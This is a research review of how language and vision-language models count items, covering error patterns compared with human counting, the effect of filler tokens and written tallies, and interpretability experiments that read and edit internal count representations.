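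When the other general-purpose models gave only a total for a divided list, they often did worse than with no bars. On lists of 11 to 30 words, 44% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's equaled the size of the largest part. In these cases, the models seem to have counted one part and reported that number as the total. When the models wrote down the partial counts, most of the remaining errors were in those counts rather than in the addition. GPT-4o got 89% of the partial counts right and always added up its partial counts correctly.

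Hasani and colleagues also traced the partial counts inside Qwen2.5-7B. They copied the internal state at one token into a new prompt with no list and checked which number the model gave. The state at the last comma of each part reliably yielded that part's size, so the model's internal count restarted after each bar. When they erased the states at a part's last word and comma, the model became much less likely to write the correct partial count.

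They then tested whether the total depended on the partial counts. In their example, one reply contains the counts 7, 4 and 8, which add up to 19, and another contains 5, 6 and 3, which add up to 14. They swapped the internal states at the second count between the two replies, without changing the numerals in the text. The totals became 21 and 12, as if the 4 and the 6 had changed places. So the model uses what it computes while writing the partial counts. The experiment doesn't show that it needs the printed numerals, because the totals changed even though the numerals didn't.

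The bars make the task easier in two ways. They give each written count a part of the list to refer to, and they keep each part short enough for the model to count directly, which doesn't depend on notes. Hasani and colleagues emphasise the second, but a change of format gives some support to the first. When they put each part on its own line with a label such as "part1:", Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on lists of 31 to 40 words rose to 64%, from 38% with bars. The new format made the parts easier to find but no easier to count. The line breaks might have helped as much as the labels.

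By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did better without written steps. On divided lists of 41 to 50 words, it was right 75% of the time when it gave only the total and 52% when it wrote the partial counts first. It could apparently combine the counts internally, though it still needed the list to be divided into short parts. For at least this model, the benefit of dividing the list has little to do with making written partial counts possible.

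The researchers also divided the lists themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models could do this unaided. To split a row of identical words into groups of eight, a model would still have to keep its place to find where each group ends. In Dai and Fan's study, the model that recounted in groups lost 40% of its capacity.

A sharper test of the explanation would vary only whether the items differ. The same models would count rows of 20 to 200 single-token words, with reasoning on and off. The words would be identical in one version and all different in the other. If written steps need distinct items to refer to, reasoning should raise counting capacity much more when the words differ.

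## How models' errors change with the size of the set

As sets get larger, the coefficient of variation of people's answers stays flat if they estimate, falls if they count with occasional slips, and rises if they count until they lose track and then guess. People also make almost no errors on sets of up to about four. Models' errors fit these patterns poorly when they count letters in text, and somewhat better when they count dots in pictures.

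### Abrupt failure on rows of letters

When models count identical letters, their errors don't change abruptly at four letters. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weaker models Dai and Fan measured, had a capacity of 12 with reasoning off.

Accuracy stays near 100% almost up to a model's capacity and then drops suddenly. Dai and Fan scanned the range around each of ten models' limits five times. GPT-5.4 was right about 80% of the time at 205 letters and 20% of the time at 216. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell more gradually, from 80% at 93 letters to 20% at 134.

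If a model estimated the count, its accuracy would decline much more slowly. Suppose its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of w × n, and it rounds them to whole numbers. It is then right 80% of the time when the SD is 0.39, half the time when the SD is 0.74, and 20% of the time when the SD is 1.97. An estimator with GPT-5.4's capacity of 208 would be right 80% of the time at about 110 letters and 20% of the time at about 554. It would also need a w of 0.0036, whereas a person's is often around 0.2.

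If models made independent slips, or counted until they slipped and then estimated, their accuracy would also decline more slowly than it does. The results look more like those of an exact method that works up to a certain length and then fails. The COV would be close to zero below that length and jump above it, unlike in any of the three human patterns.

The wrong answers also follow patterns that estimation doesn't explain. Some are off by the same amount as the row gets longer, usually by one to five items, though errors of 50 or 100 also become common in rows of more than about a hundred letters. Others are the same round number whatever the length of the row.

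Gemini 3.7 Flash shows the first kind clearly. Dai and Fan tested it on odd numbers of letters up to 479, and its capacity in that scan was 367. Above 367 it gave 47 wrong answers, 32 of them exactly 100 too low. To check whether the model was dropping a digit as it wrote the number, they also asked for the answer in English words and as separate digits. Many errors were still exactly 100 too low, 31 of 62 in words and 42 of 58 as separate digits. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, so it could still give the units correctly at sizes where its full answers were often off by a hundred.

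These figures allow a rough COV. The model gave 56 answers past its capacity, to rows averaging 424 letters. Of these, 32 were 100 too low, 4 were 99 too low, and 9 were exact. If we treat the other 11 as roughly right, the errors have an SD of about 48 and the answers average about 360, so

COV ≈ 48 / 360 ≈ 0.13

The model's coefficient of variation is close to the 0.14 of the English speakers who matched the number of spools in a cup while repeating the news. But someone estimating with a standard deviation of 48 would get the last digit right only about one time in ten, and the model got it right in 49 of the 56 answers. The two coefficients are similar because a few identical large errors can produce as much scatter as many different small ones.

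Dropping a hundred from a count resembles a mistake people make when counting aloud, such as saying "sixteen" for 26. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens before each answer, so it could have made the mistake in a written tally. But written steps can't be the only source of such errors, because Gemma 4 26B answered immediately and its most common error was to answer exactly ten too low (11 of 49).

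### Why the same models can seem to fail gradually

Hou and colleagues found that every model's errors grew as the target increased from 10 to 100, as all three human patterns predict.

They don't publish a COV for each target, but they give the mean and spread of the relative error (the distance from the target divided by the target) for each prompt. If a model's estimates followed a bell curve with no bias and the same COV at every target, the spread would be about 0.76 times the mean. For GPT-4.1 under the prompt that forbade counting, the mean was 0.08 and the spread 0.11, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio was at least 1.3 for every model under every prompt, so the answers included more near-exact hits and more large misses than such a curve would produce.

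A model that was exactly right half the time and otherwise estimated with a COV of 0.19 would match GPT-4.1's two figures. But those figures combine results for letters and words, and for reading a row and writing one, so a model that estimated well in one task and badly in another could also produce a high ratio.

Pooling may also explain why these errors grow gradually, whereas Dai and Fan found a sudden collapse. They measured GPT-4.1's capacity with eleven combinations of symbol and separator, and it ranged from 39 to 101. At 40 items the model would be mostly right in ten of the eleven formats, at 70 in five, and at 100 in two. Accuracy averaged over the formats would therefore decline steadily, even if it collapsed suddenly in each one. Hou and colleagues used many different letters and words, and their targets were ten apart, too far to show a collapse that happens within a few items.

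Another problem is that every target was a multiple of ten, so a model that rounds its estimates to the nearest ten could look as if it often counts. Suppose a model estimates 50 items with a standard deviation of 5. If it gives the nearest whole number, it is exactly right about 8% of the time. If it gives the nearest ten, it is exactly right about 68% of the time.

The direction of the errors is more informative. Llama tended to answer too low when it counted the items in a row and to write too many when it produced a row. A single miscalibrated estimate of quantity would cause both errors. If the model registers 50 items as 40, it will answer 40 for a row of 50 and write about 62 items when asked for 50. But a model that has trouble stopping would also write too many, and Hou and colleagues suggest that Llama can't compare its running signal with the target.

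### Dots in pictures

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so researchers can show them the same dot displays they show people. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a series of studies since 2023 in which these models often fail to count five or more objects. One possible explanation is the "binding problem", which arises when a system uses the same internal resources to represent several objects at once. Hou and colleagues cite Campbell and colleagues (2024), who apply this idea to vision-language models.

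Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine newer models on black dots against a white background. They report that every model was at ceiling on sets of up to four when asked for only a number. They then measured how far each model could go before its accuracy fell below 80%. This range was 6 or 7 dots for two Qwen models, 7 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The figure for Grok 4.20 was 3, which is hard to square with a ceiling at four, but the confidence interval ran from 3 to 20.)

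Several models reasoned in hidden text before giving their number, so the longest ranges don't show what a model can do without written steps. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose reasoning couldn't be turned off, used a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer, and 3,146 when there were 150 dots. With reasoning turned off, the exact range fell from 7 dots to 4 for Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini. The two Qwen models used no hidden tokens. Among the models that apparently answered directly, the exact range ended between two and seven dots.

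That is close to the human limit, but a model could reach it without a separate system for small sets. An estimator with a w of 0.06 would be right at least 96% of the time with up to four dots, 84% with six, and 77% with seven. On a test with few images of each size, such a model would score at ceiling with up to four dots and have a range of six.

Revkin and colleagues separated the two possibilities in people by checking whether precision on large sets could explain performance on small ones. Jia and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test for Qwen3-VL-32B. Its direct answers were off by an average of 1.6 on images with an average of 19 dots. For a bell curve, the average error is about 0.8 times the SD, so a constant COV would have to be about

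1.6 / (0.8 × 19) ≈ 0.105

A model with that COV would be right 77% of the time with four dots, and on about 39% of all the images. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 61%, so it must have been more precise on some images than its average error suggests. These probably included the small sets, where its accuracy was high. As in people, the errors on small sets are smaller than they would be if the COV were constant.

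*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 images of apples, butterflies and human figures, with 1 to 100 objects in each. The models had to choose their answers from a list. The list apparently contained the twelve set sizes in the test, since random guessing would score 8.34%, or about one in twelve. The table compares the four best models with a hypothetical estimator that has a constant COV of 0.12 and chooses the option nearest its estimate.

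| Number of objects | Mean relative error | Accuracy | Accuracy with a constant COV of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.02 | 95% | 88% |
| 5, 7, 11 or 18 | 0.04 | 86% | 87% |
| 29, 46, 74 or 100 | About 0.17 | 52% | 90% |

If the COV were constant, accuracy would be similar in all three rows, because the options get further apart as the numbers get larger. The models did better than this on small sets and much worse on large ones. Dividing the relative errors by 0.8 gives approximate COVs of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.21, although the fixed options distort these estimates.

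We would expect the COV to rise if someone counted until the count failed and then estimated. But some of the apparent rise comes from bias rather than scatter, because all seven models gave answers that were too low, on average, for more than 50 objects. The published averages don't separate the two.

A single mechanism that gradually loses precision could also produce what looks like a boundary. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) copied a text model's internal state at each word of a list into a new prompt and checked which number the model gave. When the words were all different, the probability of the right number was 1.00 for each of the first three words, 0.69 for the fourth, 0.57 for the fifth and 0.26 for the sixth. When the words were identical, it was still 0.84 at the ninth. If the apparent limit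 at three came from a fixed system for small sets, it should not move so far when only the words change. The researchers also found that small counts become distinct in earlier layers than large ones, with no sign of a switch between two systems.

### What models do when they reason about a picture

Asking for visible reasoning on the dot images raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 58% but lowered the smaller Qwen model's from 52% to 22% and the larger one's from 48% to 28%. Jia and colleagues found no reliable change in the other six models.

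Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on large sets when it reasoned visibly, with a range of 80 dots instead of 150. In 6 of its 30 replies about images with 80 or more dots, it counted row by row, and all six answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, wrote an estimate for each and added the estimates. Eight of these 24 answers were exact, and the 24 were on average about seven too low.

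The COV may not reveal the difference. Suppose a model divides N dots into regions of m dots and estimates each region with an SD of wm. There are N/m regions, and if their errors are independent, the variances add up to

(N/m) × (wm)² = w²mN, so COV = w√(mN) / N = w√(m/N)

When someone counts and occasionally slips, the coefficient of variation (COV), which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean, falls in proportion to one over the square root of N, the number of items. The COV can also fall this way if a model never counts but divides the set into regions, estimates the number in each and adds the estimates, provided it uses more regions for larger sets. If it always uses the same number of regions, the COV stays flat.

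*How AI Counts Things*, a blog post by an independent author and a much less formal source, describes the same habit. When shown 26 dots, Grok wrote down tallies of 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3 for five regions, added them correctly and answered 23. When the author coloured the dots in groups, Grok counted by colour and its answers rose to about 26 across five layouts. This suggests that it had been missing dots where its regions met.

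Jia and colleagues found a better way to tell counting from estimation in Flash-Lite. They let models place a numbered mark on each object, and a program drew the marks on the picture. Children count neat rows more accurately than scattered objects, because rows help them keep their place. With marks, Flash-Lite was right on 90% of regular arrangements, 79% of random ones and 71% of clusters. When it answered directly, the order reversed (51%, 58% and 67%). Neat rows helped Flash-Lite only when it used marks, which is good evidence that it used a different method with them.

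Flash-Lite's marks show that it missed about 38 of every 100 objects in photographs of 8 to 80 objects. For every 100 objects, it also marked about 4 twice and put about 25 marks where the program found no object. These extra marks only partly offset the missed objects, so on average it placed too few marks.

### What else affects the spread of answers

Psychologists measure a person's COV by repeating the same trial. With a model, the result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model chooses a token other than the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores for different numerals form a bell curve with an SD of σ at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the SD becomes

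σ√T

A temperature of 0.25 would halve the COV, and a temperature of 0 would reduce it to zero, without changing anything inside the network. The size of a model's COV is therefore not comparable with a person's. It is safer to compare how the COV changes with set size, because temperature scales the spread by the same factor at every set size, at least when each answer is a single token.

Temperature doesn't give researchers full control either. Of the 205 models in Dai and Fan's study, 33 had no working temperature setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one, but even at a temperature of 0, its measured capacity ranged from 370 to 424 over five scans.

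Some errors that look like random slips are also repeatable. A reseller offered what turned out to be one model under several names. Dai and Fan tested it under eight of those names and found that its counts were off by one at the same lengths each time, including 365 and 470. The formula for counting with slips assumes that slips are independent, which these errors were not. With pictures, much of the spread in answers may come from the layout. Flipping an image of dots left to right changed Flash-Lite's direct answer in almost two thirds of cases.

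The COV is informative only if a model's average answer rises with the size of the set, because a model can give answers with no spread without counting. According to *How AI Counts Things*, Grok without reasoning answered "25" for every image with 24 to 31 dots, so its COV was zero at each of those sizes. GPT-5.5 also had a COV of zero, but it was right every time. Like Grok, the three weakest models in Fu and colleagues' study repeated a few answers whatever the picture showed.

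Round answers such as "25" or "50" are also ambiguous. The model might be estimating, since people round when they estimate, or it might have lost count and produced a likely numeral, since round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. Hou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models count less accurately when the correct answer is a rarely used number.

The training text may also affect the spread. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers into various sentences and measured how much the internal state for each number varied in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The variation shrank as the numbers grew, roughly as the number raised to the power −0.19, whereas it should have grown if models represented quantity as people do. How often a number appears in text was the best predictor of how much its internal state varied, so a trend in a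 model's variability can reflect how people use numbers in writing. The study used written numbers rather than sets to count, so it doesn't show how models enumerate.

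## Experiments that replace the written steps with other text

A model that does worse without its written steps could be missing the number words, the marks that show which items it has dealt with, or the extra tokens to compute over. A direct answer takes away all three together. By putting different text between the question and the answer, researchers can take away one and leave the others:

| Text before the answer | Number words | Item marks | Extra tokens |
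|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Dots | No | No | Yes |
| The numerals 1 to 300 | Yes, but not matched to items | No | Yes |
| A list without numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A numbered list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A numbered list with a wrong number | Yes, but misleading | Yes | Yes |

So far, researchers have made these comparisons with different models and tasks, and only some of the tasks involve counting.

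### Filler in place of steps

In the first experiments with filler tokens, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no gain (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023, as described by Brauer, Verdun and Marks in *Reading Between the Dots*, 2026). Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only if their training includes worked reasoning for the task and that reasoning splits into parallel parts.

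The restriction to parallel parts makes sense because filler provides only some of the computation that written steps do. When a model writes "6", the numeral is fed back in at the first layer, so the next step can use every layer to build on it. A dot adds another position where the network can compute, but it doesn't feed a result back in, and the new position can only read what earlier positions produced in lower layers. Filler therefore doesn't loosen the limit set by the number of layers, though that limit matters less for counting than for many tasks.

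Some newer models do gain from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 mostly easy math competition problems. Greenblatt put ten solved examples before each problem and told the models to reply with only the number. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. For Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model couldn't write out its reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right without filler and 51% with it.

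With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the problems. Filler improved its score by only about an eighth as much as written reasoning did, so for these problems the content of the steps matters much more than the extra tokens.

Filler made of the numerals from 1 to 300 could help a model with a counting task. The model could pair the first item with 1, the second with 2, and so on, and answer with the last numeral it reached. A gain from this filler therefore wouldn't show that the model could count without number words. This hardly matters in a mathematics problem. In Greenblatt's experiment, dots raised Opus 4.5 to 50% and Latin placeholder text raised it to 51%, so the gain did not depend on the numerals.

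Other models responded differently. Adding the numerals from 1 to 100 to the prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems from 46.8% to 58.7% but made no significant difference for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with the numerals but rose to 68.3% when the prompt showed the problem ten times instead, so prompt length alone did not cause the drop.

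Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found two ways such results can mislead. One is that filler can disrupt the form of the answer. When they put animal names before the answer, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at four-digit multiplication dropped from 90.6% to almost zero, as the model wrote at length instead of giving a short answer.

When Baherwani and colleagues asked models to write the filler themselves, about 60% of Opus 4.5's replies and 90% of Opus 4.6's also contained explicit reasoning. They discarded these replies, but the remaining ones may come from easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent the written reasoning by supplying the start of the answer, as Greenblatt did, and filler still raised arithmetic accuracy by 11 points. Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this, so its apparent 30-point gain is hard to trust.

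One of their three tasks involved counting. Qwen3-235B read a short piece of computer code and said how many different variables the code assigned values to. After ten solved examples, all 17 kinds of filler raised its accuracy, including some without any numerals. The paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart. Here the model counted better with extra text that contained neither a tally nor marks for the items. Opus 4.5 and most of the other leading models were close to perfect without filler, so they didn't need written steps for this task.

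It's less clear that the filler helped by giving Qwen more room to count, because the choice of filler and its order both made a difference. Animal names helped a lot, but Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

A test on multiplication gives another reason to doubt that models use filler to work on the problem. With no solved examples, filler raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem. The gain may instead have come from a shift in the model's attention or in the position of the answer. The researchers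 didn't run this test on the counting task, but the same could be true there.

Filler also helps with questions that need little calculation. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Smaller models tended to gain the most.

### What models compute over filler

Brauer and colleagues give better evidence that models can do useful computation at filler positions. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. In the first, the model had to recall a number and add another to it. In the second, it had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. In the third, it had to work out a name and then give one of its letters. The fourth was a chain of equations, with all the numbers given in the prompt.

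Filler text raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on the equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts. It helped only when it came after the question.

To find out what the model was computing, Brauer and colleagues took its internal state at each filler token and applied the step that normally scores the vocabulary for the next token. This shows which words or numbers score highest before the model has finished processing that state. They removed whatever was common to all the questions, added up the scores across the filler, and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model. Without seeing the question, that model predicted which values the first one had been working with. They tried two models for this prediction, and the better one had the true intermediate values among its top two predictions in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model.

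These figures cover only questions that the first model answered correctly. The guessing model also inferred some answers from other text, since the list for a sum of two atomic numbers may contain the names of the elements. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers in DeepSeek's lists with random ones, success fell from 82% to 39%, so most of the correct guesses depended on the true numbers being in the list.

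Recovering a value from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues ran pairs of questions and copied the stored states at 100 dots from one question into the other. When the questions involved adding a number to a remembered fact, the model gave the other question's answer in 13% of pairs. With the equations, it did so in 6%, though its answer changed in some way in 35%. The dots were the same in both questions, so their text can't explain these changes. The model was using something it had computed at the dots. It probably had other ways to reach the answer too, because most answers didn't switch to the other question's.

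On the equations, when dots replaced the written steps, the intermediate values appeared in a pattern closer to that of a direct answer than to that of written reasoning. When DeepSeek wrote its steps, each value appeared in the internal state just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. This fits the idea that filler gives the model more positions for the same computation, but no written results to read back.

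None of these tasks is counting, and each has only a few intermediate values, whereas a tally of 50 letters would have 50. These results make it plausible that a model could use dots to help it count, but they don't show that any model uses them to keep a running tally.

### Lists without numbers

Shan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the numerals while keeping the item marks. In an appendix, they describe giving two models, with reasoning mode off, passages of about 10,000 tokens with 1 to 10 city scores scattered through them. The models had to list every record in order, each on a line with a hyphen, the city and its score, then give the total and write nothing else.

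Shan and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if every record appeared exactly once, in the right order and format, and the total was correct. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 297 of 300 passages and Gemma-4-E4B on 229, or 76%. For comparison, Gemma's direct answers were right for 37% of 1,000-token passages with five records and 33% of 20,000-token ones.

So these models didn't need to write a running count to achieve a high success rate with up to ten records, though the numerals might still help with longer lists. This is direct evidence about counting, and it rules out the simplest version of the analogy with a child reciting number words.

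The list doesn't contain the total, however, so the model still has to work it out. It might keep a tally in its internal state as it writes, or it might finish the list and then count the lines all at once. Most models can easily count ten short lines directly, so the list could help by gathering the scattered records in one place. Longer lists could distinguish the two explanations. If the model counts the finished lines directly, unnumbered lists should start to fail near the limit of what it can count this way, while numbered lists should keep working.

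Shan and colleagues didn't compare the lists with the same amount of filler, so the extra tokens may explain part of the success. The tokens probably don't explain most of it, because each line also repeats the record, which gathers the scattered information in one place.

Unnumbered lists also help networks that learn to count from scratch. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers, each with four layers, to count how often any of three given characters appeared in a shuffled string of 256. The answer was always between 1 and 10. One network wrote the matching characters in order before giving the total, as in "T, b, n, b" for a total of 4. The other gave only the total. After the same amount of training, the first was right 95% of the time and the second 21%. Numerals can't explain the difference, because the first network wrote none before its answer. More layers or longer training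 might have helped the second network, so the result doesn't show that counting without a list is impossible.

### Steps with a mistake in them

To test whether a model uses its written steps, researchers can introduce an error into one and see whether the answer changes to match. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three possible responses. The model can carry the error forward, correct it, or continue as if the altered step weren't there.

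In one example, a task about people swapping coloured balls, the researchers changed a step so that the wrong people held the blue and red balls, and the model carried the error forward to a wrong answer. In a logic problem, they changed a step so that "not true" equalled true, but the model used the correct value on the next line without comment and got the right answer.

If the final answer stays the same after researchers put an error in a written step, the model may have bypassed the step, in which case it didn't need it. The model may instead have corrected the error. To do that it must have used the step's text, and it might have relied on the step if it had been right. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the model writes after the change as well as at the final answer.

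We can't infer how much a model relies on its written steps from how much they improve its accuracy. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to models' reasoning on several tasks, none of which was counting. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, and had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy.

Even when changing the written steps changes the model's answer, the model may not be calculating from those steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers swapped operators in written arithmetic and made similar changes to other steps. Errors near the end of the reasoning had a large effect on the model's answer, but the effect became 19 times smaller when the researchers removed the sentence that stated the answer. In many cases, the model was apparently copying a stated answer.

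Numbered lists are a particular problem because their last number is the answer. If someone changes the final 7 to an 8 and the model answers 8, it may only have copied the last number. But a person who counts properly also answers with the last number, since it gives the size of the set. In experiments with numbered marks on pictures, Jia and colleagues found that only some models gave totals that matched the number of marks they had placed, so a visible count doesn't always determine the answer.

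Deleting one line from an unnumbered list would be a cleaner test. No number would appear before the answer, so if the model's total dropped by one, that total would have to come from the list.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) changed a tally partway through a count. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B received up to 400 records one at a time. It had to begin each reply with the number of records so far, then do a small task such as adding two numbers. Its earlier replies stayed in the text. It made no counting errors in 20 undisturbed runs totaling 8,000 steps.

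In a second set of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's latest reply at around the hundredth record, changing 101 to 111, for example. The model continued from the wrong number every time, and 16 to 20 records later its count was still exactly 10 too high. Its count followed the last numeral rather than the number of records or lines, even though the earlier records and replies were all still there and the jump was visible.

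This is strong evidence that the model used the written tally, and copying alone can't explain it, because the model had to add 1 at each step. But the task told the model to carry the previous value forward, so the result may be weak evidence of what a model does when someone simply asks how many items there are. Serval also didn't ask for the total without a written tally, so the experiment doesn't test whether the tally is necessary.

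Inserted text could also correct the tally. When a line giving the last correct number was added before each later record, the model returned to the true count within two records in all 20 runs.

Serval also compared this reminder with filler. Inserting irrelevant text before every record caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 records. When the correct number followed the irrelevant text each time, no run had errors. When a neutral phrase and dots of the same length replaced the number, 19 runs had errors. The extra tokens alone didn't help here. Serval notes that the reminder also reads more like an instruction than the neutral text does, so the number itself may not account for the whole difference.

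A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. In 5 of the 15 runs where Serval could test it, the model never returned to the true count and kept adding to its own wrong number.

These results come from one fairly small model that couldn't reason before replying. Serval cites work by Sinha and colleagues on a running sum, in which earlier errors made later ones more likely when reasoning was off but not when it was on. A model in reasoning mode might therefore correct a jump from 100 to 111.

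## Measurements and edits of the count inside the model

Changing a model's written steps can show whether it uses them, but not whether it also keeps an unwritten count. Researchers with access to the network's internals can look for such a count by trying to read it from the numbers that pass between layers, and by altering those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a count and changing it

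A linear readout estimates the count from the model's internal state at one position in the text. It multiplies each number h in that state by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

estimated count = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the weights on some prompts and test them on others. They usually report R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the readout captures. It implies a typical error of

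SD of the true counts × √(1 − R²)

A high R² can hide large errors when the counts cover a wide range. In a study of how a model tracks line length in a text, a readout reached an R² of 0.985. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43, so a readout with that R² would typically be off by about five characters.

Even an exact readout doesn't show that the model uses the count. The readout might also reflect something correlated with the count, such as the length of the prompt, which grows with the list. Dai and Fan checked for this in six open models, using sequences that mixed the target item with others. They could read the number of target items separately from the total length, along almost unrelated directions in the state.

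Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in one of its internal states. Suppose one prompt lists five apples and another lists eight. A researcher runs the model on both, replaces the state at the last apple in the first run with the state at the last apple in the second, and lets the first run finish. If the answer changes from 5 to 8, the copied state contained the number and the model used it.

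Researchers can also ablate a state, which means setting it to zero or to an average value. The results are harder to interpret, because a network that has never processed such a state may fail for reasons unrelated to counting. A good experiment therefore compares the ablation with one of the same size elsewhere in the network.

### Counts kept without words

In 2025, Hasani and colleagues used a form of patching they call CountScope to read the number stored at each word of a list. They also deleted and swapped states to find where a model keeps the count and how that count grows.

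In some tests, the question came after the list, and Qwen2.5-7B had apparently counted these short lists before it reached the question. Setting the list's states to zero lowered the probability of the right number by 0.73 on average, while doing the same to the question's states lowered it by only 0.03. Swapping the list's states between two prompts also tended to swap the answers. The last item's state mattered most, and deleting it alone ruined the answer.

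In another experiment, Hasani and colleagues copied the states at the last few words of one list over those at the first few words of another. If the first list has seven words and the copy covers two, the third word of the second list carries the number 8 instead of 3. The model therefore seems to number each item by adding one to the number before it, as it does when it writes a numbered list, but without writing anything.

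Hasani and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on separators, which they describe as shortcuts for tracking the count. A comma after every word is a regular marker, so a model that appears to count words may partly be counting commas.

These lists had at most about nine items, and a tally that passes from item to item can't go much further in a single forward pass, because a layer must produce the fifth item's number before the sixth item can build on it. The most letters any model managed to count in Dai and Fan's tests was 627. Even at one layer per step, that would take more than 600 layers, far more than published models have. For long rows, models must handle many items at once, perhaps by averaging over them.

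Models also keep longer counts without being asked to. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped at a fixed width. In one example, lines can be at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46 characters, counting the space, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to add up their characters, work out how much room is left and compare that with the next word's length.

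The readout with an R² of 0.985 comes from this study, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count along a twisting curve, not a straight line. The average state follows this curve as the count rises from 1 to 150, and the curve fits almost entirely within six dimensions. They also found ten components that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the counts get larger, which they compare to the way people and animals perceive number.

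The researchers then tested whether the model uses this curve. Deleting the dimensions that hold it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. So the model uses the count, although the count is closer to a person's estimate than to a verbal count. Separate readouts for each number were typically off by five characters. The model gets a more precise result by combining several attention heads, each responding to a different amount of remaining space.

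Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." It almost always hit targets of up to ten words, and its median error was under four words at a target of 24.

To find where the model kept the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues copied in the state at the token "-word" from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. The model then became ready to write the final word early, at the shorter length. This worked in layers 4 to 18 but not in later ones. At layer 18, three attention heads, which they call countdown heads, read the target length. The heads' combined output grew as the sentence went on and peaked just before the target.

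The prompt doesn't have to state the target length. When a text contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues copied the internal states at the closing marks of two short strings into a prompt with longer ones, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The model's representations of the target length and the current position both lay on curves like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

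This mechanism might explain how models write roughly the right number of words when a prompt forbids numerals and marks, as Hou and colleagues' prompt did. As the model counts down, it writes only the sentence itself, which contains no number words. This is similar to a person pressing a key about fifteen times while saying "the".

### Counts that don't reach the answer

A model can also give a wrong number while a readout of its internal state gives the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated only by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14.

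In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear readout of the count had an R² of 0.997 at the layer where the wrong answer took over, which means a typical error of about 0.2 words for lists of 3 to 15 words. Venkatesh also applied the model's final scoring step to the state after each part of each layer to see which number scored highest. In all three failing models, the wrong number took a lasting lead 85% to 93% of the way through the network. It came from a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that works on each position separately. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count.

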